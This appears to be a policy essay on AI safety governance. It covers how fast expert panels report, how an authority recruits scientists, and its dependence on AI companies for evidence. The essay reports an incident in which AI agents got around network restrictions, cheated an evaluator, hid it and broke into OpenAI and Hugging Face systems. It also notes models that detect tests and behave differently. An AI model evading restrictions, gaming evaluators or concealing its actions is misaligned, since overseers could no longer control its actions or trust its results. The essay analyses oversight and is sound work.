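Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Around 100 experts contribute to it. About 30 governments, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominate advisers who comment on drafts but do not approve them. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

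A year was too long to wait, so the writers published shorter updates in October and November 2025. At a meeting on the report in February 2026, Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous AI agents as a key risk that had emerged since the previous edition, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). These agents can work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, which reduces human oversight.

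At the other extreme, the IPCC's cycle takes six to seven years, which allows several rounds of drafting and expert review before governments approve the summary line by line. The table compares these timings.

| Advice | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO on Ebola, 2026 | Emergency declared, 17 May | Recommendations published, 22 May | 5 days |
| WHO on influenza, 2009 | US reports first cases, 18 April | Committee meets, 25 April | 7 days |
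| WHO on COVID-19 | WHO learns of Wuhan cluster, 31 December 2019 | Committee advises declaring an emergency, 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| UN AI Panel's first brief | Hugging Face discloses a break-in, 16 July 2026 | Brief published, 21 September | 67 days |
| UN AI Panel's preliminary report | First meeting, 3 March 2026 | Report published, 1 July | 120 days |
| WHO on Ebola, 2014 | WHO announces outbreak, 23 March | Committee meets, 6 August | 136 days |
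| International AI Safety Report | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 | About a year, with two updates |
| IPCC assessment | Start of cycle | End of cycle | 6 to 7 years |

The 2026 Ebola figure makes the response look faster than it was, because it is measured from the declaration and not from the first alert. A WHO committee also has a narrower task than the UN AI Panel. It answers one or two questions about one disease, using data that WHO staff have already assembled, while the Panel's report had to cover the subjects of all seven of its working groups.

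### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The panel's first thematic brief is a better test of how quickly it can respond to events. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

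The panel published its brief, labelled an "advance unedited version", on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), notes that the UN did not review or approve the findings. The panel based the brief on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and wider research. It concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that humans could keep control of more capable ones. It gave no probability for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations, though it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt.

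Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, questioned why the panel had picked this incident over others and why it had treated it as a problem peculiar to AI agents. They argued that the system had done what its makers built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI giving agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing few limits. They wanted the panel to concentrate on the company's legal liability. They also objected to language that attributed motives to the agents, such as the claim that agents "willingly took the risk" of no reward for the good of the group.

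Some of this is unfair to the panel. It said in its press release that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked, and the brief traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. If developers can't reliably keep their AI agents within limits, that is worrying whether or not the agents have motives. But the critics are right that a panel has great influence through its choice of case, and that the brief gives more attention to the behaviour of AI models than to who should pay for the damage. Outside reviewers from law or economics could have raised these points before publication.

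### What speed costs

The most obvious drawback of working quickly is that there is less outside review. The panel's account of how it wrote the July report describes only its own meetings, with wider consultation with external experts to follow afterwards. At the June briefing, the British delegate asked whether the panel would publish its methodology and how it had divided the drafting between members and non-members. In the co-chairs' closing replies, Ressa said that members drafted collectively and could challenge any wording, but neither co-chair said whether the methodology would be published. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

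Working quickly also requires people who can drop other work. Two or three meetings a week, plus drafting, is a lot to ask of an unpaid volunteer. A senior professor with assistants can manage it more easily than a lecturer with a full teaching load or someone who would lose income by taking part. If the pace continues, the members with the most free time and support may write most of the text, even though the UN balanced the membership by region and sex.

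Working quickly also narrows the choice of topics. The July report set out to cover only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. It named AI and the environment, child safety, and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects for briefs, but the Hugging Face incident came first. That was reasonable, since governments wanted to know about the incident, but two companies and an evaluator had also already published detailed accounts of it. Harms that nobody has investigated, perhaps because they fall on people with little money or political influence, are much harder to write up in two months.

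Haste can make an expert report too cautious. Ressa told the Assembly that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation, so a panel of 40 moves towards the centre. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". With only weeks to negotiate, a panel will probably leave out some claims that it could have agreed on with more time. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) describes a meeting of AI diplomats who warned of paralysis when a panel claims too little and false certainty when it claims too much. They recommended stating disagreements openly and explaining the assumptions behind them, which would also reduce the amount a panel has to negotiate.

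### Whether to publish early

The best argument for a quick provisional answer is that evidence on AI goes out of date within months. In July the panel reported that the length of certain software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November METR put the doubling time on its own tasks at about 3.6 months. By the time a report had gone through a two-year review, hardly anyone would still be using the systems it described. Governments that wait for solid evidence may lose their chance to act, a problem the panel calls the "evidence dilemma".

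A simple model can show how long a better review is worth waiting for. Suppose that half of an assessment's correct findings go out of date every h months. A fast report gets a share *a* of its findings right, and a slow report based on the same evidence gets a larger share *b* right but appears d months later. The slow report is more accurate on the day it appears than the fast one was on its own publication day only if

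d < h × log₂(b/a).

If review raises accuracy from 80% to 95%, log₂(b/a) is about 0.25, so the review is worth waiting for only if it takes less than a quarter of h, the time in which half the findings expire. That limit is three months if h is one year, and two and a half years if h is ten years. These numbers are only illustrative, but this may be why a slow process can suit climate science and fail for AI.

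Findings about what the newest AI models can do may be out of date within months, while those about who owns the computing power, or which languages AI handles badly, probably last longer. A single panel could reasonably publish quickly on incidents and capabilities and spend longer on employment or human rights.

The model also weights all errors equally, and the strongest objection to speed is that some errors do more harm than others. One false alarm that leads governments to ban something useful could do more harm than ten outdated figures. Early mistakes are also hard to correct. The panel released its September brief when ministers were in New York and paying attention, and few of them are likely to read a corrected version later. An expert group whose first drafts are wrong too often will also find it harder to get people to listen in a real emergency.

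There is some evidence that provisional advice can change substantially. The UN's earlier, temporary advisory body on AI published an interim report in December 2023 and a final one in September 2024. Global Partners Digital (2024), which had followed the work closely, found that the final report put less emphasis on coordinating norms and more on international cooperation. A government that had planned around the interim version would have had to reconsider its plans.

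The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a two-stage process for all but the main annual report. A working group would approve and publish a preliminary draft, and a final version would follow after consultation with a wider committee of experts. The UN AI Panel has taken a step towards this, as it plans to post updated versions of its September brief at the same address and list the earlier ones below, according to the brief's web page.

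WHO's rules go further, because its temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The Ebola recommendations of 22 May would have lapsed on 22 August. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the committee met for five hours on 18 August, and WHO (2026) updated its recommendations again in late November after another meeting. An expiry date, which the UN AI Panel's brief lacks, makes someone look at hasty advice again even if no one has complained about it.

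## Hiring scientists as staff, and their moves to and from industry

Unpaid volunteers can write a report or sit on an emergency committee, but they can't spend every working day testing AI models or inspecting data centres. An authority that does this work needs scientists on its payroll, and it has to compete for them with the companies it oversees.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal argument

The classic argument about how a global authority could attract first-rate scientists dates from 1946, when the United States wanted to prevent a nuclear arms race. Five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians usually call it *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, whose committee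 oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

The Authority would have taken the dangerous activities out of national hands. It would have controlled the raw materials, run the plants that made fissionable material, and licensed safer reactors to states and private operators. It would also have inspected, mainly to catch illicit mining. The consultants' reasoning about its staff ran roughly as follows:

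1. The line between dangerous and safe work is blurred, and new knowledge moves it, so the Authority must keep redrawing it.
2. Only people with a thorough knowledge of the field can do that.
3. Such people want to take part in developing the field, whose prospects had "become an absorbing interest of the entire world".
4. A "purely policing organization" offers them little of this and will struggle to hire them.
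5. The Authority should therefore do research and development as well as policing.

The consultants presented this as a reasonable hope. They wanted staff as good as those of the American atomic programme, but that programme had done much of its recruiting during a war, when patriotism and the draft limited people's choices. The third step is the easiest to doubt today. In 1946 no private atomic industry was offering physicists very high pay, so the consultants could treat interesting work as the main attraction.

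The proposal also raises the risk of capture, because a body that develops a technology acquires a stake in its success. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened regulation.

Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented an amended plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union blocked the plan, and the Authority was never created.

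### What the IAEA adds

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, received much narrower powers. It inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, but states and companies own the mines and reactors. If the consultants were right, we would expect its inspectors to be mediocre.

The IAEA's record is mixed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre and missed a secret weapons programme, part of which was on the same site. However, the rules of the time largely confined them to material that Iraq had declared, so better scientists might have missed it too. Although the IAEA did not develop reactors of its own, its analysis of samples from North Korea in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.

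The IAEA doesn't settle the argument, because its work has never been only policing. It also runs laboratories and helps countries use nuclear methods in medicine and farming. It borrows some of its expertise from governments, which lend it specialists and analyse samples in national laboratories. The consultants wanted the authority to have that expertise in-house. Borrowing has worked reasonably well for the IAEA, but it gives the few countries with advanced laboratories more influence over what the agency can find out.

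### Public AI institutes

A more recent comparison comes from AI. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models and does research but has no regulatory power. The EU AI Office, which opened in 2024 within the European Commission, enforces the AI Act. Most of the figures below come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which describes hiring as of autumn 2025, and from the UK institute's *Careers* page.

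| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Testing and research | Enforcing the AI Act |
| Initial funding | £100m ($135m) | €46.5m ($55m) |
| Staff in autumn 2025 | About 250, of whom 90 technical | More than 125 |
| Advertised pay | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed |
| Who can apply | Almost any nationality for technical posts | EU citizens |
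| Hiring | One or two skills tests and two to four interviews for technical posts | Several months |

The institute has since grown to more than 100 technical staff and receives £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. The EU office has also grown. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, a commissioner told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

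On 2 August 2026 the office gained the power to demand access to frontier models and to fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit responsible, slightly fewer than the commissioner did. On 31 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If they all join that unit, it will roughly double. Eight think tanks want the unit to have 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report on their open letter.

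This seems to support the 1946 argument, since the research body hired faster than the regulator. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director at the UK institute and later became its chief scientist. He had expected to give up technical research to advise on policy, but he writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he had underestimated how much good research people could do outside the companies. In the same post, he invites readers to apply for his old job, so he had a reason to make it sound attractive.

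But the two bodies differ in many other ways. The UK institute had more than twice the initial funding, paid more and could hire Americans. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, says its founders set it up to avoid much of the usual government bureaucracy. The EU office can't recruit from outside the Union, and it is under political pressure to balance all 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, says Europe has few AI specialists and many of them prefer London or Paris to Brussels. Any of these differences could explain the gap without the 1946 argument.

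A global authority could recruit from every country, which would avoid the EU's biggest handicap, but it might still need security vetting. At the UK institute, the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten or more. So an institute can hire a foreign scientist quickly but be unable to show her some of the most important evidence. No international equivalent of this clearance exists for AI, and governments would have to agree on one.

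Public bodies also hire staff from one another. At least two people left the EU office for the UK institute in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from the institute to the office. A new global authority would probably recruit some of its first specialists from the same national institutes it would rely on for help.

### Politics and turnover

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation shows that scientists also need some confidence that their jobs will last. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The head of the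 centre's parent agency has been acting director since.

The government has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials. By November, two former officials said the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office, and it had stopped publishing its research. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

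The UK institute has been more stable, but its leadership has changed too. Irving left after about two years to found a non-profit research organisation in California, and the institute lists Yarin Gal as a former research director. It had an interim director in May 2026, and by the end of November its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

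Britain's new government is also disbanding the department that houses the institute. Computer Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, as warning that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, in which time about three generations of frontier models appear. A global authority with many member states might be less affected by one government's reorganisation, though it could still lose a large part of its budget if a major donor withdrew.

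### What companies and the UN can offer

The UN aims to pay professional staff enough to attract people from the best-paying national civil service, and it has long used the American one as its benchmark. A mid-career UN specialist in New York or Geneva earns very roughly $150,000 a year after tax. This compares well with the UK institute, where pay for everyone except senior leaders is capped at £145,000 (about $195,000) before tax, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

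But for people who could work at a leading AI company, the relevant comparison is what those companies pay, not civil-service pay. Transformer reports that technical staff there can easily earn seven-figure packages, and a few have received hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet many of the UK institute's employees turned down multimillion-dollar offers in order to serve what some call a "tour of duty". So idealism and interesting work do attract people, as the 1946 consultants hoped. It is less clear whether they would attract enough people for a much larger organisation, and people who already have savings can most easily afford the lower pay.

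Only around 1% of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities have gone into government, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2024). In 2011, about 41% went into industry and a similar share into academia. By 2022, 71% went into industry and 20% into academia. These figures cover only two countries and predate most of the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

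### Ways to recruit, and what they cost

A special pay scale is the simplest remedy. The UK institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the normal civil-service salary for technical staff. Higher pay widens the pool of candidates and may persuade staff to stay, which keeps their knowledge in the organisation. But it does little to reduce their dependence on a future employer. If a company would pay an official $1 million, raising the official's salary from $195,000 to $250,000 closes only about 7% of the gap.

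Short fellowships attract people who have recent knowledge and would never become career officials, but everyone is soon looking for another job. Suppose each person stays T years, the authority needs g years to fill a vacancy, and arrivals are spread evenly. The average employee then has T/2 years of experience in the post, and a share g/(T + g) of posts is empty. With two-year terms and six months to hire, the average experience is one year and 20% of posts are empty. With seven-year terms and the same hiring time, the figures are three and a half years and about 7%.

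The IAEA normally limits professional staff to seven years, with exceptions. Under its statute, the agency must also keep its permanent staff to a minimum. Such limits let people of more nationalities serve and prevent a small group from running a department for decades, which gives some protection against dominance by a single school of thought. But an inspector who must leave after seven years has to think about their next employer, which may be a company or their own government. The limit also removes people just when they have learned to recognise an odd result.

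Secondment, the loan of an employee for a fixed time, is faster than ordinary hiring because the person keeps the old job and often the old salary. Those ties also make it the riskiest way to hire for independence, since an engineer on loan from an AI company has reason to favor the company that will decide on her next promotion. Loans from universities or national laboratories raise fewer concerns about industry influence, but a government that pays for its own experts can choose which ones to send, and poor countries can rarely afford to send any.

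Under a joint appointment, a scientist divides the week between a university and the authority. This may be the best way to combine current scientific knowledge with institutional memory, because researchers can keep publishing while staying with the authority for many years. Joint appointments work less well for urgent or secret work. They also leave the scientist partly dependent on a university department that may rely on company money.

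The 1946 consultants would have added interesting work to this list. For AI, copying their plan fully would mean building frontier models, so the authority would compete with the firms it regulates. Research on safety and testing methods would avoid most of that problem. Ho and colleagues would put safety research and rule-setting in separate institutions. This would keep the regulator from promoting AI but could leave it with the jobs that scientists least want.

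### Two theories of the revolving door

Nearly all these remedies assume that people will move between the authority and industry. Economists have two main theories about how the prospect of a company job affects officials while in office. One is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. The other is that they work harder and enforce more strictly, because doing so builds their skills and shows employers how good they are.

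Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found evidence for the first theory in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a study of the US patent office. Some examiners later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. The economists linked examiners' decisions to their later careers and found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms.

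Three findings make it much less likely that patent examiners were lenient toward firms they later joined simply because they had always respected those firms' work. Much of the leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was greatest in years when firms were recruiting. The patents were also of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found mostly the opposite in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*. They followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who had worked on 284 civil cases of misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the penalties relative to investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients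 against the SEC had generally been tougher than their colleagues, though there was some evidence that those based in Washington had been lenient.

The difference may come from what the future employer wants. A law firm that defends companies wants someone who knows how to win a case, and strict enforcement by the SEC brings the firm clients. A firm that files patents benefits directly when an examiner approves its applications, and outsiders rarely notice a single generous decision.

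Research on banking doesn't completely support either theory. *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traces the careers of American bank regulators using a large sample of CVs. More regulators left for private jobs during booms, and better-educated ones tended to leave sooner. Moves in both directions rose when enforcement was intense, which doesn't fit the idea that regulators simply trade leniency for jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi thought the evidence fitted better with a third possibility, that regulators have an incentive to favour complicated rules because companies will then pay for people who understand them.

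Former officials may also be paid for their contacts. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied American lobbyists who had worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by an average of 24%, although their knowledge of policy had not changed. The study does not cover how they behaved while in public service, but it suggests that an authority should worry about whom its former employees contact.

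### How far this applies to a global AI body

An inspector of frontier models could feel both kinds of pressure. AI companies value people who can find flaws, and the UK institute's testers share their findings so that the companies can fix them. Being strict in this work helps an inspector's career. Fining a company or delaying a release is closer to the patent case, because the firm loses money and will remember who was responsible. Officials who hope for company jobs would plausibly be thorough in finding problems but more hesitant to stop a product.

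The temptation to please future employers is stronger because there are few leading AI developers. A patent examiner who offends one law firm can still apply to hundreds of others, but an AI specialist who offends one frontier company loses a substantial part of the job market, unless a rival becomes keener to hire them as a result. Waiting periods between jobs would reduce the temptation, but they would also put off some of the applicants the authority most needs.

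Staff also come from industry. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, became the UK institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Kwak's account of cultural capture is a reason for caution about such appointments, since officials may trust former colleagues and share their outlook without wanting anything from them. But the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including models from its leaders' former employers, and it would have far fewer people able to find such gaps if it excluded everyone who has worked in industry.

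At a global body, many employees would return to their own governments, and none of these studies covers such moves. An inspector who expects a post in a foreign ministry could be lenient with that country's laboratories for the same reason that an examiner favours a future employer. Researchers could not easily detect this from the authority's own decisions. At 12 major licensing decisions a year, it would take more than 23 years to accumulate as many cases as the SEC study had.

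## Dependence on companies for evidence and practical knowledge

Even an inspector who never wants a job at an AI company needs the company's cooperation, because frontier AI developers own the models, the test results and most records of what went wrong. A climate scientist who doubts one temperature record can check it against others, but an expert who doubts a developer's account of a training run usually has no other source to check.

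### What developers know and outsiders don't

In its July report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described an "information asymmetry" between companies and society. Companies largely design the methods for testing their own models, and they set the risk levels at which they will hold a model back. Laws require some disclosures, but government experts mostly depend on the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasted AI with medicines and aircraft, which are independently assessed, and concluded that assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

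University researchers can't easily fill the gap, since 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector. They can test a released model, but it may detect the test and behave differently. One way to check whether a model is being honest is to train a second program on its internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If the model is closed, outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them access to that activity.

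A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel relied heavily on the kind of evidence it had warned about, including for its benchmark scores and its estimate of how fast the tasks that AI agents can complete are getting longer. They argued that the panel can't call self-assessment a structural weakness and then use the results without explaining how it corrects for that weakness.

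The objection is partly fair. The critics group "developer-adjacent" evidence with evidence that developers produce, which overstates the dependence. For example, the panel took its chart of benchmark scores from Epoch AI, a research group outside the companies. But outside groups also depend on developers for access to closed models. The panel could easily have told readers who produced each important result and whether anyone else had been able to check it.

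A company can mislead experts without falsifying anything, because it chooses which results to share. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. Each test has a 50% chance of revealing the flaw if it exists, and never raises a false alarm. The company shows the expert three clean results. If it ran only those three tests, the chance of a flaw falls to

(0.1 × 0.5³) / (0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9) ≈ 1.4%.

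If the company ran ten tests and shared only three that the model passed, the expert has learned almost nothing. Even a flawed model would pass at least three of ten tests about 95% of the time, so the chance of a flaw is still about 9.5%. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which real tests often aren't. Even so, an expert needs to know how many tests a company ran as well as how the model did on the ones it shared.

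Having experts assume that any result a company withholds is bad would not work well for AI. It would give companies with good results a reason to publish them, but companies also have legitimate reasons to keep results secret, such as keeping a dangerous technique from criminals or a training method from rivals.

### Requests, legal powers and inspections

The easiest way to get evidence is to ask companies for it. Anthropic has let METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, review several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. These reviews have sometimes been critical. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI automating AI research.

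But the company sets the terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication. It did neither, but an evaluator in that position knows that the company can refuse the next request.

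Legal powers remove some of that dependence. The EU AI Office can now fine developers and demand access to frontier models. The EU Scientific Panel can't use those powers itself, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the panel has two ways to get the office to act.

The panel can ask for a company's documents or other information. One member makes the case as rapporteur, and at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise the request. They must show that the information is necessary and proportionate to the panel's work. The request goes to the European Commission's AI Office, which can grant or refuse it.

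The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which needs a simple majority, or 31 votes if all 60 members vote. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the AI Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model or request safety measures. It can also designate the model as posing a systemic risk, which gives the developer further duties on risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

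Under these powers, the panel needs facts to support an alert but may need the company's documents to get them, and the AI Office can decline to request those documents. The office will sometimes have good reasons to decline, such as when a request duplicates its own work, but it could also decline because it is short of staff or wants to avoid a dispute with a large company. Without the documents, the panel would have to rely on published research, leaks, incidents and its own tests of released models.

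Experts from the panel may also evaluate models for the Commission. How much they learn will depend on what they can examine. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, misses some of the worst risks. By then, the developer may have used the model internally for months. The risk also depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs the model. Apollo Research points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it.

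Inspectors also need to test a model together with its "harness", the software that lets it act as an agent. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that a better harness could make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. She added that reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A right to inspect only released models would therefore be too narrow, much as the nuclear inspectors' rights were in Iraq.

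### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these evaluators are there by agreement with the company.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, but it decides what belongs in those categories.

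Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic, looks more independent than Accenture, the consultancy Anthropic also chose. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

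OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

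All four can publish, though the details vary. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* let the company ask for redactions of confidential information and for delays before publication. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the accounts of METR's work at Anthropic.

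| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in agreed categories, as judged by Anthropic | Redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
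| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether it mattered | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions mattered |

Transluce can give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers can see the findings that aren't public. However, OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

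In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx notes that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The team can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently.

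OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. But the approval rule will probably discourage the people evaluators most need to hear from. An engineer who thinks a manager has ignored a warning is unlikely to tell evaluators if the company will learn about the conversation.

METR's first assessment at Anthropic shows what evaluators can gain from working inside a company. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast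 as before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, a big improvement on the three clean test results in the example above, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

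Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this isn't good enough for a science as young as the study of AI risk. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so outsiders can form their own views. Otherwise nobody can easily tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, and companies, which currently choose their evaluators, can pick the friendly one. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

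The negotiators also discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, to prevent leaks. This would make comparisons harder. When METR added models from all developers to its analysis, its estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4, and it could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier progress had been understated or its models were less tuned to the tests. A global authority would need people who can look inside several companies, with a right of access that a company can't withdraw after a bad review. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators.

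### Using the companies' models to review the evidence

Advisers who do get access may have more material than they can read. The UN AI Panel reported that using AI to screen scientific literature may have cut the workload by about 60% in some research settings. This would greatly help unpaid experts, but many of the best models come from the companies under assessment. METR has already faced this problem. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI for the assessment, and METR used most of it to analyse data.

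Nothing suggests that this skewed METR's findings. But a model's output could be biased towards its maker without anyone intending it. For example, the model might screen out papers that make some kinds of criticism as irrelevant, and reviewers would be unlikely to notice the omission. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company might also be able to work out what the experts are investigating.

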